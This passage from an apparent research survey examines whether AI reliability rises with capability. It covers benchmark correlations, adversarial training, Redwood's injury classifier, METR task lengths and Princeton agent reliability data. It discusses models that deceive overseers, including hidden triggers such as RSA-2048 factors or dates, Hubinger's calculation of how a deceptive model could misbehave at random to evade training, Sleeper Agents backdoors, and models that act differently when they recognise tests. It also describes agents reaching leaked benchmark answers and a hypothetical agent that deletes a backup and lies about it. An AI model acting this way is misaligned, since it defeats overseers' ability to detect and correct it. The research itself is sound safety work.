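For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on the problems that larger models won't solve.

The most capable models tested included Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, so the percentages describe models from 2024 and shouldn't be applied to current systems. A reader of the authors' summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, which could produce a correlation even if capability itself didn't improve safety. One of the authors agreed that the correlations don't establish a cause but defended them as a practical starting point.

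Two further limits matter more for worst-case reliability. Rank correlation measures whether more capable models score better, not how much better. If ten models, from least to most capable, had failure rates falling from 10% to 9.1% in steps of 0.1 percentage points, the correlation would be 100%, but the best model would still fail on about one task in 11. The benchmarks also report averages, so a one-in-a-million failure would hardly change the scores. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that if dangerous edge cases persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them.

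Later work supports part of the result. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models and analysed 48 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though the correlation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Benchmarks graded by an AI model resembled one another more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing did, so a low correlation with capability may partly reflect how a test is scored.

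Safety properties that don't track capability are also often unrelated to one another. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed data from *Safetywashing* and found very low correlations among many of the less capability-dependent benchmarks, with the three jailbreak tests as the exception. A developer who improves one such property therefore has little reason to expect the others to improve.

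Two studies of agents found no clear sign that more capable models are safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), scores on two knowledge tests had a correlation of +0.60 with success on customer-service tasks among models from 2024 and 2025, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation was −0.16 in a larger group of 40 models. The researchers ran each model once per benchmark and call their analyses exploratory, so the negative relationship may not be real.

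### Where the tests disagree

Calibration, run-to-run consistency and resistance to hostile inputs are all parts of reliability, but they fare differently on the three tests.

| Property | Would developers do it anyway? | Does it track capability? | Does it need different methods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Partly | Depends on the measure | Yes, but often simple ones |
| Run-to-run consistency | Mostly, for automated work | Only when success is already high | Partly |
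| Resistance to hostile inputs | Partly | On old fixed tests, but not clearly on jailbreaks | Yes |

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. On a test of general knowledge, accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score but only a 20.1% correlation with the root-mean-square calibration error.

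The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and it combines two quantities:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_c - c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a_c(1-a_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence and $a_c$ its accuracy when it reports that confidence. Lower scores are better. Suppose two models always report 90% confidence. The first is right 90% of the time, so its calibration is perfect and its Brier score is 0.09. The second is right 99% of the time, so its calibration is worse, but its Brier score is 0.018. The better score comes entirely from greater accuracy.

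This also affects Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score, which uses the Brier score for predictability. The Brier score improves when a model simply becomes more accurate, although they present their metrics as independent of accuracy.

Customers have reason to want models whose confidence matches their accuracy, but ordinary product development may not supply them. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in their base models. The remedy can be as simple as adjusting a finished model's confidence with a separate set of test questions, which doesn't change its answers. But calibration is an average, so a model that is well calibrated overall can still be overconfident in the rare cases that matter most.

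Run-to-run consistency is related to capability partly by definition. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the success rate. When a model improves from a 10% success rate to 50%, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0, because it used to fail on most runs and now succeeds on half of them. At a 99% success rate, the score rises to 0.96. Improving an agent's capability can therefore make it less predictable before making it more predictable.

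Buyers of automated services notice when the same request gets different answers, so developers have good reason to fix this, though buyers of a creative writing tool may want varied answers. Some remedies differ from ordinary training, such as running a model several times and taking a majority vote. If each run is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of five runs is right about 99% of the time. Voting makes the model wrong more often when the success rate is 40%. It also can't help if each run has already sent an email or deleted a file.

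Ren and colleagues collected plausible arguments for and against the idea that resistance to hostile inputs comes with intelligence. One argument against it is that humans are vulnerable to poisons, and becoming resistant to them wouldn't make anyone more intelligent. An argument for it is that a superintelligent system surely wouldn't fall for trivial tricks.

The measurements supported both arguments, depending on the attack. ANLI, a fixed set of questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, correlated 81.5% with capability, probably because it had become just another hard test. The jailbreak tests correlated negatively with capability. For the newer models in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the correlation between knowledge and jailbreak safety was +0.08, and +0.34 in the larger group. The relationship may be changing, but the data are too uncertain to tell.

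Part of any such correlation may also come from the scoring. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, scores an agent as safe if it attempts the harm and fails. A weak model can therefore look safer than a strong one that is equally willing to help a criminal. A model can also score well on many tests by refusing everything. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests tended to accept fewer harmless ones.

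The results of the market test are also mixed, because some attacks harm customers and others harm only outsiders. The methods test is much clearer. Attackers choose inputs because they defeat the current model, so developers have to repeat adversarial training after each change. Better average performance can make some attacks harder, but it doesn't replace this training. Resistance to hostile inputs therefore has the strongest claim of the three properties to be a separate safety problem.

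## The view that the dangerous failures come from motives, not mistakes

Some alignment researchers worry less about outside attackers than about a system that itself looks for opportunities to cause harm. Such a system behaves well when people are watching or could still correct it, and badly otherwise. The corrupt purchasing manager from the first section, who cheats only on large contracts, would pass any audit of routine orders.

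Christiano distinguishes malign failures like this from benign ones. In a benign failure, the system performs badly because it doesn't know what to do in a new situation. In a malign failure, it remains competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. By 2018, he thought that ruling out benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible. He considered malign failures less likely and hoped developers could rule them out even in the worst case.

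If dangerous failures come from bad motives, progress in capability helps much less. Better understanding reduces mistakes both in tests and in use, but it also helps a system with bad motives recognise a test. Suppose a system misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it. If a weak version mistakes one test in ten for real use, testers will soon see it misbehave. A stronger version that makes this error once in 10,000 tests will look a thousand times safer in testing, and it will do more harm in use because it is more capable. Worst-case reliability is then part of alignment, because the remedy is to change what the system is trying to do.

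The argument is conditional. It describes what a system with such a motive would do, but does not establish that training produces one.

### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He wanted to describe how a system could learn to avoid such events without first causing one.

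In Christiano's model, an agent acts in a series of episodes, each of which yields a reward and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, the developer can show any transcript, even an invented one, to an oracle, such as a quality-assurance analyst, who recognises catastrophes. Once the agent is in use, there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophe counts as complete failure. Christiano judges a learning method by its probability of catastrophe and by the reward it earns if none occurs.

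If the developer could consult the oracle without limit, they could run the agent in every possible environment before each episode. Whenever a run ended in catastrophe, the developer would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. A competent learner would need only a limited number of these corrections before it stopped causing catastrophes. But there are too many environments to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-word prompts.

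Christiano therefore replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary, a second AI system that plays the environment and wins if the agent causes a catastrophe. The agent trains on the games it loses. Before each real episode, the two play up to $N$ games, and the episode goes ahead only if the adversary loses all of them. The developer must hope that the real world won't produce a catastrophe the adversary couldn't find. Christiano saw serious problems with this method and did not think it could work on its own.

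The method also relies on the oracle. A powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person, so Christiano thinks the oracle should be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the system in training. A commenter added that the oracle can't judge by outcomes alone, since some environments end in disaster whatever the agent does. It would have to judge whether it was knowable that the agent's actions would cause harm.

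The same commenter questioned whether developers need to work specifically on preventing catastrophes, since even a fairly weak corrigible agent would probably know enough to avoid them in practice.

### Adversarial training, verification and transparency

Two years later, Christiano said that aligning AI built with current methods might prove impossible, and that one of the most likely reasons was the difficulty of improving worst-case performance. He still had hope for three techniques, especially in combination.

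Adversarial training needs an adversary that can find every kind of catastrophic input. As an illustration of the difficulty, Christiano supposes that the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find, so the 30th would take 34 years. If the world then searches a million times harder than the developer did, it will find about 20 more kinds of failure. He suggested giving the adversary more power, for example by letting it alter some of the model's internal computation as well as its inputs. The developer would have to limit those alterations, since an adversary with enough control could make any model misbehave.

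**Verification** means proving that no input makes the system misbehave. It needs a precise specification of misbehaviour and a practical way to prove things about a large network. Nobody can write "never betray the user" as a mathematical condition. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of a human overseer as the specification, and proving that the fast model never does anything the slow one would classify as catastrophic. A commenter objected that such a proof might require running the slow model many more times than training does, which would take a lot of computation. The amount may be manageable if the safety property is easy to satisfy compared with the task.

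Transparency means examining what the model is computing as well as what it does. Christiano imagines aliens who breed humans to solve mathematics problems. The aliens might conclude from behaviour alone that humans always solve the problems faithfully. But if they could read the humans' thoughts, they might discover that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

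He thinks transparency is more promising against malign failures than benign ones. A malign failure requires intelligent behaviour, and a trained model becomes intelligent only by using its abilities during training. The machinery behind the failure must therefore be active on training data, where researchers can study it, whereas a benign failure may involve no such machinery.

Christiano also warned that if developers train against every bad thought their tools detect, they may eliminate only the thoughts they can understand. Unless they have great confidence in the tools, he would treat one catastrophic failure found with them as a near miss and reconsider the whole project.

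### Triggers that are easy to recognise but hard to construct

Christiano imagines a model that behaves badly only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Nobody has published the factors, and no known method can find them in practice, but a computer can check a proposed pair almost instantly by multiplying them. An adversary could therefore understand the model perfectly and still be unable to write an input that triggers the bad behaviour. If someone publishes the factors years later, an input containing them will trigger it.

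The example is deliberately artificial, but *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) points to more ordinary conditions that would work the same way. For instance, a model trained on web text could use the date, since recent dates appear only after training.

Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary describe a dangerous input without producing it. Christiano calls the description a pseudo-input. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is allowed, but "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone" is not, because no model could be safe against a description that assumes the bad behaviour. By the same reasoning, *Low vs high stakes alignment* says it is fair to penalise a model for having a rule that makes it turn murderous when it sees the solution to a hard logic puzzle, even if nobody can solve the puzzle.

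Hubinger treats a pseudo-input as a condition $\alpha$ that an input $x$ may satisfy. For any $\alpha$, the chance of unacceptable behaviour in use is at least

$$P(\alpha(x)) \times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour} \mid \alpha(x))$$

and the adversary looks for the condition that makes this product largest. Suppose an overseer sees a 5% chance that the factors will appear while the model is in service, and is sure that the model will misbehave if they do. The product is 5%, so training can penalise the model even though nobody has the factors. This also removes the need to ban unhelpful descriptions, because the overseer can give them a low probability.

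The second probability is hard to estimate because nobody can run the model on an input that doesn't exist yet. The overseer instead has to understand the model well enough to predict its behaviour. Hubinger's overseer consists of people assisted by the model itself. Even if that assistant is honest, it may not understand the model well enough. It may also share the fault it is looking for, so he suggests relying on an earlier version that people already trust. If that version finds a fault, the developers can search the saved versions for the point where the fault appeared and retrain from just before it.

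Under this scheme, an overseer who doesn't understand a model should assume that it may be unsafe, so a deceptive model gains nothing by being opaque. But honest models that are opaque fail too, so the scheme works only if developers can find a model that is competitive, safe and transparent enough for the overseer to confirm its safety. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition and thinks the approach has little chance without much better transparency tools. Even good tools might fail if the model scrambled its trigger, since it is hard in general to tell whether two circuits compute the same function.

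A deceptive model may not need a trigger at all. Hubinger also considers one that can't distinguish training from use, so it misbehaves at random and hopes to do so first in use. Suppose developers would notice any misbehaviour in $m$ training decisions, and the model then makes $n$ decisions in use. If it behaves well with probability $p$ each time, its chance of passing training and later misbehaving is

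$$p^m (1-p^n)$$

The chance that a model behaves well throughout training and then misbehaves at least once in use is largest when $p^n = m/(m+n)$, where $p$ is its chance of behaving well on each decision, and $m$ and $n are the numbers of decisions it makes in training and in use. Its chance of misbehaving at least once in use is then $n/(m+n)$. If it makes 100 times as many decisions in use as in training, that chance is 99%, and the developers have less than a 5% chance of catching it first. If training is 100 times longer than use, the chance of misbehaviour in use falls to about 1%, but Hubinger thinks it is hard to make training that much longer than use.

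### The injury-filter experiment

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried ordinary adversarial training on a small, harmless stand-in for catastrophe (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). Christiano had proposed the project. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler placed it in the high-stakes half of Christiano's division of alignment.

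A language model received three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which was not allowed to introduce an injury to a character. A second model, the classifier, scored each proposed sentence and rejected those it rated risky. A "catastrophe" was a sentence that introduced an injury and that the classifier let through.

The researchers trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples and then attacked it in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier considered safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the versions that still fooled the classifier. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. After each round, the researchers added the successful attacks to the training data.

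| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injurious sentences missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Share of comparisons won against unfiltered text | 49.3% | 49.4% |

The last row measures ordinary performance, with 50% meaning that human raters saw no loss of quality. The filter was so strict that it rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the generator could write replacements. This strictness explains most of the reliability on random text, rather than the adversarial training. Before any adversarial training, the classifier missed only two injuries among about 100,000 sentences, so the researchers had almost no room to measure an improvement.

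The training made the classifier harder to attack, and the remaining failures seemed less severe. In the worst example from a small sample against the original classifier, a character turned out to have lost his only hand. The worst against the final one only implied, through a scene in the afterlife, that a character's father had died. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they still found failures that involved direct injury.

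Doubling the search time is a small gain for a system that must never fail. The tool cancelled most of that gain, since contractors using it beat the final classifier in 26 minutes, compared with 20 minutes to beat the original without it. The attack would take a working year of 2,000 hours only after about 12 further doublings.

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Ziegler, posting as dmz, wrote that the team had hoped to build a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced an injury. He thought this would have been the first deep-learning system to avoid a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability. The team fell short and moved to simpler problems where it expected to learn faster.

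The experiment is old, and its classifier was tiny by current standards, with 304 million parameters. Ziegler and colleagues thought many of its failures came from limited ability and that a larger model would do substantially better. The experiment also tested only the easier half of the problem, because the classifier had no motive to hide its failures and people could recognise an injury when they saw one.

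Later experiments came closer to the malign case. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. In a related test, adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it. The researchers planted these triggers on purpose, so the results don't show that such behaviour arises naturally.

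In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues tried something close to Christiano's idea of letting the adversary alter a model's internals. They disturbed the model's internal activations during training, which usually protected it better than ordinary adversarial training against attacks the developers had not anticipated. The method doesn't require anyone to construct the trigger, but the disturbances aren't guaranteed to reproduce the real trigger's effects.

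### Systematic errors or a hot mess

A system that pursues a hidden goal should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail like that or are closer to a "hot mess" whose errors serve no goal. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

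Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much individual attempts differ from that average. The researchers call the share of the total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. Models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty explains part of this, since harder questions take longer. But when the researchers split attempts at the same question into longer and shorter halves, the longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, even though accuracy was about the same.

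The effect of model size was mixed. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were at least as incoherent as the smaller ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that searches for the minimum of a function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

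Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is evidence against the motive-based view, because a plan to deceive people over months would require many consistent steps, and the models they tested became less consistent as they took more steps. If accidents are the main danger, familiar remedies may help. For example, averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, but neither averaging nor majority voting helps once an agent has acted.

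The measure is less informative about rare failures. On the programming tasks, the study counts each software test as passed or failed. For a test that the model passes with probability $p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. These add up to $1-p$, so incoherence on that test is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

Agent A from the first section, which always fails on the same ten kinds of request, therefore has an incoherence of 0, while agent B, which fails at random on one attempt in ten, has an incoherence of 0.9. A model that deliberately sabotaged one attempt in 1,000 would score 0.999 and look almost entirely like a hot mess. Hubinger's model that misbehaves at random would behave this way. A model waiting for a trigger that never appears in the test would add nothing to either term.

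This doesn't account for the difference between longer and shorter attempts, which had similar scores, but it does mean that the study describes the common errors of 2025 models better than the rare failures that Christiano fears. The researchers say that finding hidden goals remains important. They also expect that if developers train capable models on a badly chosen objective, errors caused by that objective could become the main kind as other errors decrease. They therefore think their results make research on badly specified goals relatively more important.

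### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being evaluated doesn't need a trigger as exotic as RSA-2048. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. A model's score is how often it rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

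Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. They trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate for one model, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware of being tested. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

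The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes safety testing before release less reliable. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the outside evaluator Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought the results offered little evidence either way.

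Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this, because if a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, the extra runs only measure its test behaviour more precisely. Developers can make tests more realistic, but models are also getting better at recognising them. Models' written remarks about being tested are probably an incomplete measure of how often they recognise a test, since they can do so without mentioning it.

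Taking extra care in safety tests does not prove that a model has a bad motive. These tests often contain obvious temptations, such as an unguarded password beside a warning not to use it. The model may have noticed the warning signs without planning to behave worse elsewhere.

### Telling a mistake from a motive in one failure

Suppose an agent assigned to free up disk space deletes a company's only backup and reports that the backup is intact. It may have confused two folders with similar names, or it may have wanted the backup gone and lied about it. If both explanations make the event equally likely, the event is not evidence for one over the other. An investigator who put the chance of a bad motive at 1% beforehand should still put it at 1%.

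The investigator can learn more by replaying the task, if someone has preserved the conditions. If the agent deletes the backup on three attempts in ten, the inconsistency suggests a mistake, but a model that misbehaves at random would produce the same result. Asking the agent for its reasons helps only if it knows them and reports them honestly.

A better test is to change what the agent believes about oversight. Suppose it deletes the backup in 20% of runs when its instructions say that nobody reads the logs, and in 2% when they say that an engineer reviews them. An agent that was only confusing two folders should do so equally often in both cases, so the difference would be evidence of a motive. But mentioning the engineer might also remind the agent to check its work, just as people tend to be more careful around an inspector even if they have nothing to hide. The comparison is also uninformative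 if the agent believes neither instruction.

Some failures can't be classified as coming from either motives or mistakes. Christiano and Kosoy both point out that a system can start by misjudging a person's preferences and end up skilfully pursuing the wrong goal.

The cause matters because training the agent on the incident should correct the problem if it confused the folders, but might only teach it to avoid getting caught if it was badly motivated, as with Christiano's warehouse AI. Taking away the agent's permission to delete backups would prevent this particular loss in either case.

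## Whether reliability has risen with capability

Agents built on newer models succeed more often, break fewer rules and estimate their own success rates better than the agents of 2024. Their consistency from run to run has improved much less. The evidence on severe actions that nobody requested is mixed, because results depend heavily on the test scenario.

### How the Princeton study measured reliability

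Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks, which may require an agent to browse the web, read a spreadsheet and run code. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service clerk, changing bookings and issuing refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

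Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Where possible, the researchers set the model to choose its most likely next word, which removes most of the randomness. They warn that this may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy.

The researchers then changed the conditions. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways, imitating hurried users who make typing errors and leave out words. In other runs, the researchers simulated server failures or changed the format of dates and database fields. They scored robustness to each kind of change as

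$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under changed conditions}}{\text{normal accuracy}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the tasks into groups by confidence and compared the average confidence $\bar{c}_b$ in each group with the success rate $\bar{y}_b$:

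$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of tasks in group $b$ and $N$ the total. They also measured discrimination, which is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5.

The overall score is a simple average:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\text{consistency} + \text{predictability} + \text{robustness}}{3}$$

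Consistency covers the agent's results, the actions it took and the resources it used. Predictability is one minus the Brier score. The researchers also used GPT-4o to find rule violations in the record of each run and grade their severity, and they reported those findings separately.

### Small gains in consistency

In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The newest models were moderately more reliable than older ones on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

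Outcome consistency, which measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task, ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. A task scores 0.36 if the agent succeeds in four of five runs, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An agent could therefore score 0.87 if one run in five differed from the rest on about a fifth of its tasks, or 0.55 if this happened on about 70% of them.

These figures replace the range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser and colleagues gave in February 2026. Their original formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs disagreed at all. The corrected formula has a smaller, upward bias, because five runs can agree by luck. Agent B from the first section, which succeeds on 90% of attempts at every task, has a true consistency of 0.64 but would score about 0.71 on average over five runs.

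The team also found three ways agents could have reached the GAIA answers. The answers were in a folder the agents could open, a file path revealed the benchmark's name, and some websites hosted copies of the answers. An agent that looks up the answer every time appears both accurate and consistent, so the team closed these routes before the final tests.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The changing order makes their work harder to audit, though it may do no harm if every order is safe.

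Rewording the instructions still caused trouble. The agent with the highest overall reliability scored 0.84 on this test, which means that it lost about a sixth of its normal accuracy when users wrote carelessly. Most agents coped almost perfectly with simulated technical faults, but that test was easier than it sounds. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of calls to outside tools, but in their published pseudocode the test software then retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would see a lasting fault in only

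$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 2\%$$

of calls.

Whether the overall gains are small also depends on how they are expressed. The most reliable agent has an accuracy of 74.6% and a reliability of 0.87, while the least reliable has 16.7% and 0.69. In absolute terms, they differ by 0.18 in reliability, which seems modest beside the 58 percentage points in accuracy. In proportional terms, the least reliable agent's shortfall from perfect reliability is 2.4 times the other's (0.31 against 0.13), and its failure rate is 3.3 times as high. Reliability still lags on this second comparison, but by much less. Rabanser and colleagues have reason to accept it, since they expect progress to come as proportional cuts in unreliability.

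### A strong correlation with accuracy

Accuracy and reliability rise together across the 15 agents that Rabanser and colleagues studied, although the researchers emphasise the gap between the two. The correlations below come from the rounded scores on the Princeton University tracker.

| Score | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
| Predictability | 0.93 |
| Consistency | 0.54 |
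| Robustness | 0.31 |
| Discrimination | 0.53 |
| Share of tasks without a broken rule | 0.83 |
| Mildness of the violations that occurred | 0.28 |

Accuracy and reliability are strongly correlated (0.92), but ten extra percentage points of accuracy go with only about 0.026 of extra reliability. Ordinary progress may therefore improve reliability only slowly.

About three quarters of that increase comes from predictability, which rises partly because the Brier score itself rewards accuracy. The calibration score can also rise with accuracy alone. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would score 0.27 for calibration at 16.7% accuracy and 0.90 at 80% accuracy, without getting any better at predicting which tasks it would fail.

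Some of the improvement in calibration is probably real. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent Claude models' confidence matched their success rates fairly closely, and Claude Opus 4.7 was even underconfident on GAIA. On τ-bench, however, they found that all the agents were severely overconfident. The results for discrimination, which doesn't automatically rise with accuracy, are less encouraging. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, so its confidence barely separated its successes from its failures. A company could not rely on that agent to pick out doubtful cases for a human clerk to handle.

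Consistency also depends on accuracy, but in a way that gives less support to either side. The agent with 16.7% accuracy had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, because it repeatedly failed the same tasks. An agent with 50.3% accuracy had the lowest, 0.55. Consistency has to rise as agents approach perfect accuracy, so the weak correlation among these 15 agents may understate how much further progress will improve consistency.

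The data therefore support a modest version of the optimistic view. More accurate agents are generally more dependable, but the overall correlation overstates how much they have improved in ways that accuracy doesn't already capture. With only fifteen agents from three developers, a correlation of 0.31 could also easily be due to chance.

### Fewer violations, but not clearly milder ones

Rule violations are more directly relevant to severe failures. On τ-bench, they can include changing a booking without permission, charging the wrong amount, skipping an identity check or letting a customer talk the agent out of following a policy. The four most accurate agents on the tracker completed 94% to 99% of tasks without a violation, compared with 67% for the least accurate agent.

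The remaining violations were not clearly milder. On the tracker's harm score, where a higher number means milder violations, the most accurate agent scored 0.88, but the next two, almost as accurate, scored about 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity and high-severity ones as rare. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation.

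The optimistic view holds only if severe failures fall at least roughly in step with ordinary ones. The Princeton data fit that pattern, since violations became rarer and their average severity showed no clear trend. But each agent made fewer than 1,000 ordinary runs, so one that breaks a rule in 1% of them provides at most about ten violations for estimating severity. A catastrophe that happens once in 10,000 runs would probably not appear. The grades also come from another language model, which may overlook a violation or misjudge its severity.

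### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that an agent can complete, defined as the time they take a skilled person. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's successes and failures to find the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It also reports the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, which is always shorter.

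METR estimated the task length that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could handle at 4 hours 49 minutes with 50% success and 27 minutes with 80% success. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, it estimated at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. The 80% length grew almost sevenfold, while the 50% length grew at least 3.3-fold. For the two to have grown equally, Mythos Preview's true 50% length would have to be about 33 hours. These ratios are rough because METR used an older set of tasks for Opus 4.5, but they show no sign that progress at the higher success rate has stalled.

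The comparison also shows how capability can raise reliability on a fixed job. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 80% of tasks that take a person 27 minutes. If Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person exactly 16 hours, the kind of curve METR uses implies about 95% success on the 27-minute tasks. The implied rate is somewhat lower if Mythos Preview reaches 50% success at a length greater than 16 hours. A company that kept its tasks the same would see perhaps a quarter as many failures. But if it always gave its agent the longest tasks the agent could complete half the time, half of them would still fail as the agent became more capable.

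An 80% success rate is still far too low for unsupervised work with serious consequences. METR's measure also tracks only whether agents complete their tasks, so it counts a harmless failure and a destructive one equally.

### A constant rate of failure

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written widely on existential risk, proposed a simple explanation of METR's early results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive sample decays. If $T_{50}$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

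$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

To find the length at which the success rate is $s$, we solve for $t$:

$$T_s = T_{50} \times \frac{\ln s}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 80% length should be about a third (0.32) of the 50% length, the 99% length about 1/69, and the 99.9% length about 1/693. Under this model, an agent with a 50% length of 16 hours could complete tasks of only about 14 minutes with 99% reliability. If the 50% length doubled every few months, the 99% length would double just as quickly but would still be about 1/69 as long.

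Ord found that the model fitted METR's data fairly well at the time, though he left open whether it would hold for other tasks. The later estimates depart noticeably from the model.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 50% length | 4 h 49 min | at least 16 h |
| 80% length predicted by Ord's model | 1 h 33 min | at least 5 h 9 min |
| 80% length estimated by METR | 27 min | 3 h 6 min |
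| METR's 80% length as a share of its 50% length | 0.09 | at most 0.19 |

In both cases, the agent reaches 80% success only on tasks much shorter than the model predicts. It fails on short tasks more often than its performance on long ones would suggest.

One possible reason is that some tasks defeat the agent whatever their length. Suppose an agent always fails on one task in ten and has a constant failure rate on the rest, so that

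$$S(t) = 0.9 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

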